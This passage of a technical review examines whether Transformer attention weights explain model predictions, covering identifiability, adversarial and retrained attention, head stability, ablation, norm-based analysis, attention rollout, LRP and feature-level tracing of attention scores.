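The second set of weights is 0.25 lower on each of A and B and 0.25 higher on each of C and D. The value vectors of A and B have the same sum as those of C and D, so the output stays the same, but the most heavily weighted token changes from A to C.

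*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that, once a text is long enough, the attention weights in every head can change without changing the head's output. The paper calls the weights identifiable if the output determines them uniquely. An output with d components sets d conditions on the weights, and the requirement that they sum to one adds another. A text of n tokens therefore leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. For example, with four tokens and two components, there is at least one such direction. The value vectors in each head of BERT have 64 components, so a direction is guaranteed once the text has 66 tokens. With 512 tokens, every row of the attention map has at least 447.

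Attention weights must also be non-negative, which limits how far we can move them. In the example, we can take at most 0.30 from A and B before the weight on B becomes negative, and move at most 0.10 the other way before the weight on D does. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so we can always move the weights at least slightly in both directions.

That room can be tiny, however. If A has a weight of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, we can shift the weights by only 0.01 either way. If one token has all the weight, there is no room at all unless that token's value vector is a weighted average of the others. The argument is therefore much stronger for attention spread over many tokens than for concentrated attention, which is the kind people most often display as an explanation.

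Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of each row of attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but the correlation between them fell as texts became longer. Effective attention can contain negative weights, which makes it harder to read as a distribution.

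The argument so far allows any set of weights. But Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a head can only produce weights that come from its own queries and keys. If the keys have 64 components, the matrix of scores before softmax has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent. They took IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps that left the head's output unchanged. Every map required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce.

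Attention weights are therefore harder to replace than Brunner and colleagues' proof implies. But Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed their alternatives at random, and a targeted search might find some that the head could produce. They still consider the weights prone to being non-unique. Their more reliable remedy is to lengthen the value vectors. In one-layer classifiers with 512-component value vectors, the weights were identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, with no loss of accuracy.

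In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that a modified form of effective attention restores attention as an explanation. They remove only the changes to the weights that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so each row still sums to one. They report that the original and adversarial weights from the earlier experiments then become the same, within numerical precision.

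Their proof that the modified weights are never negative is wrong. In the four-token example, weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01 become 0.25, 0.25, 0.73 and −0.23. Also, two sets of weights with the same output become identical by construction. The modified weights are therefore another way of writing the head's output, and they can't be used to tell which of the original heatmaps was right.

The classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested allow even more freedom, because they output a single probability. As Wiegreffe and Pinter observe, such a model reduces an average IMDB review to a weighted average of 179 numbers, one per word. The weights can change in at least 177 independent directions without changing that average. Alternative weights were therefore certain to exist, and the experiments could show only how much they differed from the original ones. If the encoder gives nearly every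 word the same number, almost any weights will produce nearly the same prediction. Bibal and colleagues cite later work on recurrent models which found that all words in a text had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

### Retraining the model with different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as if they were independent of the model. A trained component computes the weights, and the other layers learned to work with it. The adversarial search bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each text, so it did not produce a model that would produce those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that involve training models and ran them on six of the original classification datasets.

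They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training the same LSTM with uniform attention weights and comparing its F1 score with the ordinary model's. The first two columns of numbers below show the results, and the other columns are from a later test.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, its own learned weights | Simple model, weights from the LSTM | Simple model, weights from the adversary |
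|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

Learned attention improved F1 by less than one point on the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because changing weights that a model barely needs can't show whether attention explains anything. They kept SST as a borderline case. The small gain on the news datasets weakens part of the 2019 evidence, but it also gives little reason to display a newsgroup classifier's attention weights as an explanation.

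To measure how much attention varies by chance, they then trained the LSTM eight times with different random seeds, which set the initial parameter values, and compared the attention distributions. The distributions were surprisingly similar on SST, but for patients without diabetes they differed considerably between runs. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients are therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

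The third test examined whether the weights pick out informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the trained LSTM, froze them and gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without any context. On all four datasets, this network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, and worst with uniform weights. On IMDB, the simpler network with the LSTM's weights slightly outperformed the full LSTM. The LSTM's attention had therefore found words that are useful even without a recurrent encoder. This is evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but it does not prove that the LSTM relied on those words.

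For the last test, they trained a whole model to imitate the predictions of the original LSTM while attending to different words. Its loss for each text was

TVD(new prediction, old prediction) − λ · KL(new weights ‖ old weights)

The number λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. This adversary had to use the same parameters for every text, so it had much less freedom than a separate search for each one. Even so, on all four datasets it matched the original F1 score to within about one point, with an average divergence of more than 0.4 out of a possible 0.69. On IMDB, the divergence reached 0.615 while F1 stayed at 0.905.

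On diabetes, by contrast, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, slightly below the score with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than the earlier search suggested. In one review that both kinds of adversary classified correctly, the search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several words.

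They also gave the adversary's weights to the simple network. The last column of the table shows the results. On IMDB and SST, the network did much worse with these weights than with uniform ones. On anaemia, it did as well as with the original weights, perhaps because the adversary's attention had changed less there. Wiegreffe and Pinter see the poor scores as evidence that the adversary's attention is not an equally good alternative.

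The same result also supports their opponents. On IMDB, the adversary predicted as well as the original LSTM while attending to words that, on their own, hurt the simple network's predictions. Its encoder must have carried the evidence from the informative words to the positions that received the weight. Ordinary training happened to produce attention on informative words, but the architecture didn't require it. Work cited by Bibal and colleagues shows that developers can even train a model so that its attention maps hide what it relies on.

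The claim that attention can be an explanation without being the only one fits a review in which several passages would each be enough for the verdict. Highlighting only one of them is then incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace accept this possibility, although they would prefer a model to highlight every sufficient passage.

The claim fits less well when the encoder has copied the verdict to "was", which lets the weight move there. The model did put its weight on "waste", but more evidence is needed to say that this is why it predicted a negative review. Changing the weights can't distinguish between the two situations, since the prediction stays the same in both. The test with the simple network comes closer, because it removes the context that lets "was" stand in for "waste".

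### Single texts, sentence pairs and translation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifying single texts. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues extended the tests to sentence pairs, question answering and translation in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), again mainly with recurrent models. They made the attention weights uniform during both training and testing, made them uniform only during testing, or shuffled them during testing. The table shows accuracy in per cent, or BLEU for translation, followed by the change each treatment caused.

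| Task and dataset | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Topic, AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Inference, SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Inference, MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| Questions, CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
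| Translation, News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the weights depend on. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, it compares every word's vector with the same learned query. The weight then acts as a gate that controls how much of each word passes through, based on that word's vector. In "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", for example, the largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad", which express both positive and negative sentiment. With sentence pairs, the weights on one sentence also depend on the other. In translation, they depend on what the decoder has produced so far. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning in sentence-pair tasks and translation, but not in single-text classification.

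The inference results need a different interpretation because the model depends on attention by design. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the vectors from the first sentence. The second sentence can influence the answer only by changing the weights, so making them uniform removes its influence. Accuracy on SNLI then falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve.

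When Neely and colleagues retrained the LSTM with uniform attention, its performance barely dropped on the same two datasets, presumably because its classifier could get information about the second sentence in another way. How much a model depends on its attention weights therefore varies with its architecture as well as the task. This objection applies less to the translation results. A decoder with uniform weights still receives the average of all the source vectors, and on Multi30k it kept about two thirds of its BLEU score when trained that way.

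The drop in accuracy shows that the weights carry information the model needs, but they may still explain single predictions poorly, because the word with the largest weight was not necessarily the decisive one. Vashishth and colleagues tested this more directly by erasing the largest weight and comparing the effect with that of erasing a random one. The difference was small for single texts, even when the weights differed considerably, but substantial for sentence pairs and translation.

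For Transformers, the difference between tasks largely disappears. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in one layer after another of BERT and of a translation Transformer, and performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. In the translation model, shuffling did the most damage in the first part of the decoder and in cross-attention, where it almost cuts the decoder off from the source. They note that the gate argument does not apply to self-attention, because each token has its own query and so its own set of weights.

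BERT's many layers probably matter too. Shuffling attention in the recurrent classifiers changed one weighted sum just before the output, whereas in BERT each shuffled layer passes its errors on to the next. This is another reason not to apply the 2019 results to Transformers. But shuffling every map in a layer is crude, and the resulting damage doesn't show that any single map explains a prediction.

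### Do retrained Transformers attend in the same way?

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a similar random-seed test on language models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 variants of small GPT-style decoders, with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. They trained each variant with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times and each 12-layer variant five times, changing only the random seed between runs.

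The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model may correspond to head 7 in another. Bali and colleagues therefore compared each head's attention maps on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of each retrained model, and kept the best match. They compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with identical proportions, and averaged the best matches over all retrained models.

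In an 8-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Letting a head match one from any layer raised the scores only slightly.

A score of 0.70 may overstate the agreement because it reflects the best of 8 or 16 candidates. Even unrelated heads also resemble each other somewhat, since the first row of every decoder map puts a weight of one on the first token.

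All heads add their outputs to vectors that pass from layer to layer, and these vectors were more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why retrained models behave alike even though their attention differs. But they measured the stability of vectors and heads with different statistics, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to harm predictions more than removing a stable one, though the correlations were small and noisy.

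Training with weight decay, which discourages large parameters, made attention heads considerably more stable in the deeper models, and those models predicted almost as well as they did without it. Some of the variation in attention therefore comes from training choices that barely affect a model's performance.

These results limit what one can generalise from a single model's attention maps. A middle-layer head that links verbs to their subjects may be particular to one training run and not reflect how Transformers in general process grammar. A map can still be faithful to the model that produced it, because if two models reach the same answer in different ways, accurate descriptions of them will differ.

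### Intervening on whole heads

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the shift in Transformer research from looking at attention maps to changing what heads do. The basic experiment, ablation, sets one head's output to zero and measures how much worse the model performs. A milder version replaces the output with its average over a dataset, so that later layers receive inputs closer to those they received in training. In this literature, researchers use attention maps to form hypotheses about what a head does and interventions to test them.

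The evidence is most persuasive when an intervention has a specific effect. Kadem and Zheng describe work in which researchers identified heads in a vision-language model that seemed to deal with colour. Reversing these heads' contribution made the model leave colours out of its image descriptions, and amplifying it filled the descriptions with colour words. In another experiment, suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34–51%, considerably more than suppressing randomly chosen heads. Such selective effects would be hard to explain if the heads had only been active when colour or toxic language came up.

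Ablation has some of the same weaknesses as the 2019 tests. Removing a head can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may partly result from that unusual state. Other heads can also take over the removed head's function, which makes it look less important than it was. If a head serves several unrelated purposes, ablation shows that it matters but doesn't identify those purposes.

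Ablating a head also tests more than its attention map, because it removes the attention weights together with the value vectors and the matrix that turns them into the head's output. A large effect shows that the model depended on that output, but different weights might have produced nearly the same output. To test the map itself, a researcher has to change the weights and keep the rest of the head, as Jain and Wallace did. In a Transformer, it makes sense to check first whether the head's output changed at all, since in a long text the weights can change considerably without affecting it.

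## Why can a token with a large attention weight contribute little?

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is small. An attention map shows only the weights. It also covers only one layer, and by the upper layers each position already holds information from many tokens.

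### The weight times the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, developed a measure that includes both factors. They write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙ f(xₙ)

Norm-based analysis scores token j by the length of the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to token j, and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix.

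Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and the tokens' vectors f(x) have lengths of 0.05 and 2. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the second contributes one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A heatmap of the weights would highlight the first token, although the second contributes ten times as much.

The first token still has an effect, because the weights must sum to one. Without it, the second token would get the full weight and its contribution would grow from 0.4 to 2. A large weight on a short vector reduces the head's whole output at that position, but people don't usually read a large weight in a heatmap this way.

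Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages. The length of f(x) varied within each head, with a standard deviation that averaged 22% of the mean. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Earlier studies had found that BERT gives large weights to the classification token, to the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage, and to full stops and commas. In the norm-based analysis, these tokens generally contributed little because those with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the existing hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information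 to collect. Attention sinks are the extreme case of tokens with large weights and small contributions.

BERT also appears to reduce the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its f(x), with a rank correlation of 0.75, whereas the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Rarer words therefore get slightly larger weights, but looking only at the weights would still miss most of BERT's preference for them.

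Effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on a head's output, gives similar results. When Brunner and colleagues applied it to BERT, the peak in attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last few layers. Both methods use the same value vectors, so their results are not entirely independent.

Norm-based analysis can also mislead, because it measures a vector's length but not its direction. Two tokens that contribute (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0) both score 0.4, yet their contributions cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The measure still corrects the worst misreadings of attention maps. In a translation model where some heavily weighted tokens have value vectors near zero, Kobayashi and colleagues used it to extract better word alignments.

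### How much a layer mixes in

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the analysis to include the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows it. They split the result at each position into a part from the position's own input and a part from all other positions, then computed

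mixing ratio = length of the part from other positions / (that length + length of the position's own part)

The table shows the average ratio in per cent on Wikipedia text, depending on what the measure takes into account.

| Included in the measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention weights and vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with half of the result assigned to the residual connection | 48.6 | 47.9 |
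| Attention weights and vectors, with the actual residual vector | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

More than 80% of the attention block's output at a position comes from the position itself, mainly because the residual connection carries much longer vectors than the heads produce. The attention maps alone suggest that almost all of it comes from other positions. The share from other positions was higher in shallow models, at 37% in BERT-tiny compared with 15% in BERT-large. It also varied between tokens. BERT mixed relatively large amounts of context into masked tokens in its middle and later layers, as expected, since it has to infer those words from their surroundings.

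The decomposition of the attention block is exact, but it excludes the feed-forward block, which can strengthen or weaken the information attention adds.

Small amounts of mixing accumulate over the layers. If each of 12 layers replaced 18.8% of a position's content with content from elsewhere, and none of the original returned, about 8% of the original (0.812¹²) would remain. This estimate is rough because lengths do not compound so neatly, and it shows only how quickly mixing can build up.

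Brunner and colleagues measured the accumulated effect with Hidden Token Attribution, which uses the gradient of a position's vector with respect to each input token. They found strong mixing, with a token's share in its own position falling at every layer, although it usually remained the largest single share. They also trained a simple mapping that recovered the original token from its vector, though less reliably in later layers. In the upper layers, a weight on the position of "cat" therefore applies to a blend of tokens that usually still contains some information about "cat".

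### Attention rollout, step by step

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back through the blends to the input tokens. Their attention rollout first averages the maps of all heads in a layer. It then mixes the averaged map A in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to represent the residual connection:

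Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Finally, it multiplies the adjusted maps of all layers together, with the last layer on the left.

Here is an example with two tokens and two encoder layers. Each pair contains an invented weight on "cat" followed by one on "sleeps".

| Row | Layer 1 | Layer 1, adjusted | Layer 2 | Layer 2, adjusted | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.83, 0.17) |
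| sleeps | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.54, 0.46) |

Two paths lead from the word "cat" to the final vector at "sleeps". In the first, the information stays at "cat" in layer 1 and moves to "sleeps" in layer 2, which gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. In the second, it moves to "sleeps" in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2, which gives 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, for a total of 0.54. In layer 2, "sleeps" attends mostly to its own position, but rollout still ranks "cat" first because that position already contains so much information from "cat".

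Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the adjusted weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each input token to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "cat" gets 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 and "sleeps" gets 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65. Flow often gives several tokens similar scores, while rollout distinguishes them more sharply.

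They tested both methods on a small six-layer encoder that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the scores in the classification token's row with the effect of blanking out each word. The table shows the average rank correlation.

| Scores | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
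| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Plain weights matched the effect of blanking out words well only in the first layer, where each position still represents its own word. In that layer, they matched it almost as closely as rollout did over the whole network. This result did not hold for DistilBERT trained on film reviews, where the final correlations with gradients were 0.09 for plain weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

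### What rollout leaves out

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection have equal influence in every layer. This implies a mixing ratio of nearly 50%, but the average measured in BERT-base in 2021 was 18.8%. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it counts a separator's large attention weight in full even when its value vector is very short. Multiplying the attention maps together carries this error through every later layer.

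Rollout also gives the same result whichever prediction is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to a vision Transformer, notes that rollout estimates how much each image patch contributes to the classification token, regardless of which class scores highest. If a picture contains a dog and a cat, rollout can't separate the evidence for "dog" from that for "cat".

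In decoders, the causal mask biases rollout towards early tokens. Suppose a decoder has two tokens, and the second divides its attention evenly between them in every layer. After rollout adjusts for the residual connection, the second token keeps 75% of its own contribution at each layer and takes 25% from the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so it receives nothing from the second. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 0.75¹², or 3%, to the second token and 97% to the first, whatever the words are. Abnar and Zuidema, who developed the method for encoders, warned of this bias and advised normalising the weights by the number of positions each token can attend to.

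*AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in generative decoders: large artefacts at the last two patches of an image, perhaps also caused by the mask. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short texts, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method, which manipulates attention and observes how the output changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, which had to be adapted for this use.

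*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more careful about what the method can support. It uses terms like "influence" and "information flow" only for the propagation that rollout defines, not for how the model's vectors actually develop.

Later decomposition methods still follow information through the layers, but they replace attention weights with better estimates of how each layer mixes information between tokens. Some multiply norm-based scores that include the residual vector and layer normalisation, and newer versions also cover the feed-forward block. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) takes an experimental approach, Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change. Value Zeroing outperformed earlier measures in three kinds of evaluation, all on text encoders. There is no gold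 standard for what happens inside a model, as the paper acknowledges, so even agreement among several evaluations is indirect evidence.

### Local attention and global contribution

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how much a head's attention map differs from what the head collects from the original text. They used BERT-base on 1,800 sentence pairs of at most 64 tokens, short enough that a head's output normally corresponds to only one set of attention weights. With Hidden Token Attribution, they computed how sensitive each head's output was to the vectors entering its layer and, separately, to the original input tokens.

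Attention weights correlated closely with the local scores, at above 0.85 for 90% of heads. Their correlation with the original tokens fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. An attention map from one of those last layers is therefore a poor guide to which words have reached the head.

In the attention maps, heads in early layers attend mostly to preceding positions and heads in later layers mostly to following ones. But when traced back to the original tokens, the information that later heads collect comes about equally from both sides. The positions to the right already contain information from words further left, so a head that attends to the right also collects information from the left.

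Part of the close local agreement follows from the method. If the attention weights stay fixed, the derivative of a head's output with respect to a token's vector is the token's attention weight times the value matrix, and that matrix is the same for every token. A token can therefore get a high score even if its value vector is near zero. Norm-based analysis measures how much the vector contributes to the output, which is different from how sensitive the output is to the vector.

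This helps reconcile two findings about separators. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators contribute little, while Pascual and colleagues found that they store general context, which heads retrieve by attending to them. Pascual and colleagues' scores sum to one for every head, so they show what makes up the information a head collects, not how much it collects. So a separator may pass on very little information, even if that information comes from the whole text.

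### Two theoretical results

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas that relate attention weights to gradients and to the coefficients of LIME's linear model. The classifier it studies has a single attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer that turns the classification token's output into a score. It has no residual connections or feed-forward blocks.

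With a single head, multiplying their gradient for token t by the token's input vector gives

gradient × input = αₜcₜ + αₜsₜ(cₜ − F)

Here αₜ is the attention weight, sₜ the score before softmax and F the model's output. The number cₜ is the result of applying the final layer to the token's value vector, and can be positive or negative. The first term is the token's direct contribution. The second term arises because changing the token's vector also changes its attention weight. A larger weight raises the output if cₜ is above the current average and lowers it if cₜ is below.

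Both terms contain αₜ, so gradients and attention correlate to some extent. But both also depend on cₜ, which the attention map doesn't show. Lopardo and colleagues describe a review in which averaged attention ranked "popular" highest, while the other methods favoured "questionable". Only LIME and gradient × input marked "questionable" as counting against a positive verdict.

LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately proportional to αₜcₜ minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces the word. If the final layer cancels a token's value vector, cₜ is zero, so the first product is zero however large the attention weight αₜ is. Lopardo and colleagues consider this an advantage of LIME.

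The LIME formula depends on stronger assumptions than the gradient formula. All words in the text must be different, the text must be long, and the exponentials of the scores must stay between two fixed positive limits as the text grows. The last assumption makes every weight shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. The proof therefore doesn't cover concentrated attention, where one token has most of the weight and removing it would redistribute that weight among the others. The formula still matched LIME's output well on a 99-token review with repeated words.

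While this analysis favours attribution methods over attention, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, question the attribution methods themselves. An additive model gives each word a fixed score and adds the scores up:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ)

LIME fits such a model around one input. People often use Shapley values and similar scores as if removing a word would lower the output by exactly that word's score.

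Leemann and colleagues prove that a Transformer cannot compute an additive function, apart from trivial cases in which the output is constant or depends only on the first token. For example, if an additive model gives the word "perfect" a score of 1.5, it adds 1.5 each time the word appears. When a Transformer reads a text that contains only the word "perfect", all the value vectors are identical and the attention weights sum to one, so each head's output is the same for one "perfect" as for three. Every later step then receives the same vector, so the proof extends to any number of layers.

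The proof assumes that the model has no position information, which real Transformers have. It also assumes that the text contains only the repeated word. If a fixed classification token comes first, as in BERT, attention weight shifts from that token to the repeated word as the text gets longer, so the average changes. The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem for judging real models.

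Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified Transformers on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule, then tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The outputs hardly changed with the number of repetitions, however many layers the models had. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule well. Random texts from the training data rarely repeat one word many times, so the Transformers presumably learned other ways to predict the labels of ordinary texts.

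The SLALOM model replaces the single score with two. Each word has a value, which is its effect when it stands alone, and an importance, which sets its weight relative to the other words through a softmax. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so any other word could easily outweigh it. When up to ten words were removed from a text, SLALOM predicted the Transformer's new output with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor. But it did no better than SHAP, on average, at ranking words by the effect of deleting them.

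The theorem also doesn't rule out additive explanations of single predictions. It shows that no additive model matches a Transformer on every text, whereas LIME only needs a model that matches well on variants of one text. Still, attention weights and attribution scores both give one number per word, so neither can describe the effect of removing several words if that effect can't be described with one number per word.

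### Treating the weights as constants

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. At an attention head, LRP has to divide the score between the attention weights and the value vectors. One variant, AttnLRP, assigns half to each, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Another, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes everything back through the value vectors.

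*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both variants with leave-one-out scores on BERT-base classifiers. The table shows the average correlation.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On the short texts of SST, treating the weights as constants more than doubled the correlation, with the largest gains from middle and later layers. On the long reviews of IMDB, it made almost no difference. You et al. suggest that the contributions of words overlap more in longer texts, which makes the effect of removing a single word harder to predict.

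Much of AttnLRP's error has been attributed to the softmax step. The method approximates softmax by a straight line around the current scores. If all scores are large and similar, the weights are nearly equal and the approximation shows little difference between tokens, even though removing one might change the output considerably.

Splitting the credit for a product equally between its two factors also makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the factors 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives all three factors the same score, because setting any one of them to zero would remove all 24.

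This result doesn't mean that attention weights are unimportant, because CP-LRP still uses them as multipliers and ignores only what determined their values. CP-LRP also did slightly worse than AttnLRP on SST when You and colleagues removed words in order of importance and compared how quickly the prediction changed. They didn't test a decoder or a larger language model.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

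*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, distinguishes between which positions a head moves information between and what information it moves. The query and key matrices determine the positions through the attention weights. The value and output matrices determine the information, and together they produce the vector f(x) from norm-based analysis. Because these matrices are separate, they can respond to different parts of a token's vector. For example, a token may match a query perfectly because it is a separator, but contain almost nothing that the value matrix picks up.

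The two sides are separate in the mathematics, but training seems to coordinate them. Jermyn and colleagues trained an auxiliary network with 100,000 features, each representing one recognisable kind of information, to reproduce the attention layers of an 18-layer Transformer. Features that learned both what to move and where to move it were generally easier to interpret than features that learned only the content. When each feature could use only one head, the network needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that a single behaviour is often spread over several heads, so one head's attention map may show only part of it. Jermyn and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary and regard why models attend where they do as the main open problem.

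Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, address that problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their earlier method for tracing a model's computation treated attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a text about "Aunt Sally" by writing "Sally" after a second "Aunt", the method showed only that the model had attended to the first "Sally", not why.

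The newer method decomposes the score before softmax. A score is a product of the vectors at the query and key positions, and each vector is approximately a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features, and the pairs with the largest terms raised the score most. In the example, the relevant heads gave higher scores to names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only in these heads' score computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

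In another experiment, the model had to answer whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads that attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit, and another group that does so when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed from yes to no.

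The features that these heads picked up at "banana" were fairly generic and did not clearly differ between the true and the false statement. The main difference was in which heads attended, which is visible in the attention weights but would have been missed by an analysis of the moved content alone.

The method explains a token's score but not its weight, which also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. Researchers still have to look for important competitors by hand. The features reproduce the model's vectors only approximately, and in a multiple-choice example the resulting errors hid how the model recognised the correct answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* has the same goal and searches for small sets of directions in which queries and keys align, such as those for categories of meaning.

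These explanations each cover a single prompt, and Kamath and colleagues do not expect a head to have the same role everywhere. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also warns that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset. The article introduces HeadVis, a tool that displays a head's attention patterns, its outputs and the features on both sides.

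## How concentrated is attention on single tokens in encoders, decoders and cross-attention?

Whether an attention map can serve as an explanation depends partly on how concentrated each row is and whether the rows agree with one another. When one token has nearly all the weight in a row, it seems clear which token matters. But this doesn't help explain a particular word if almost every row has its weight on the same full stop.

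### Four measures and three small maps

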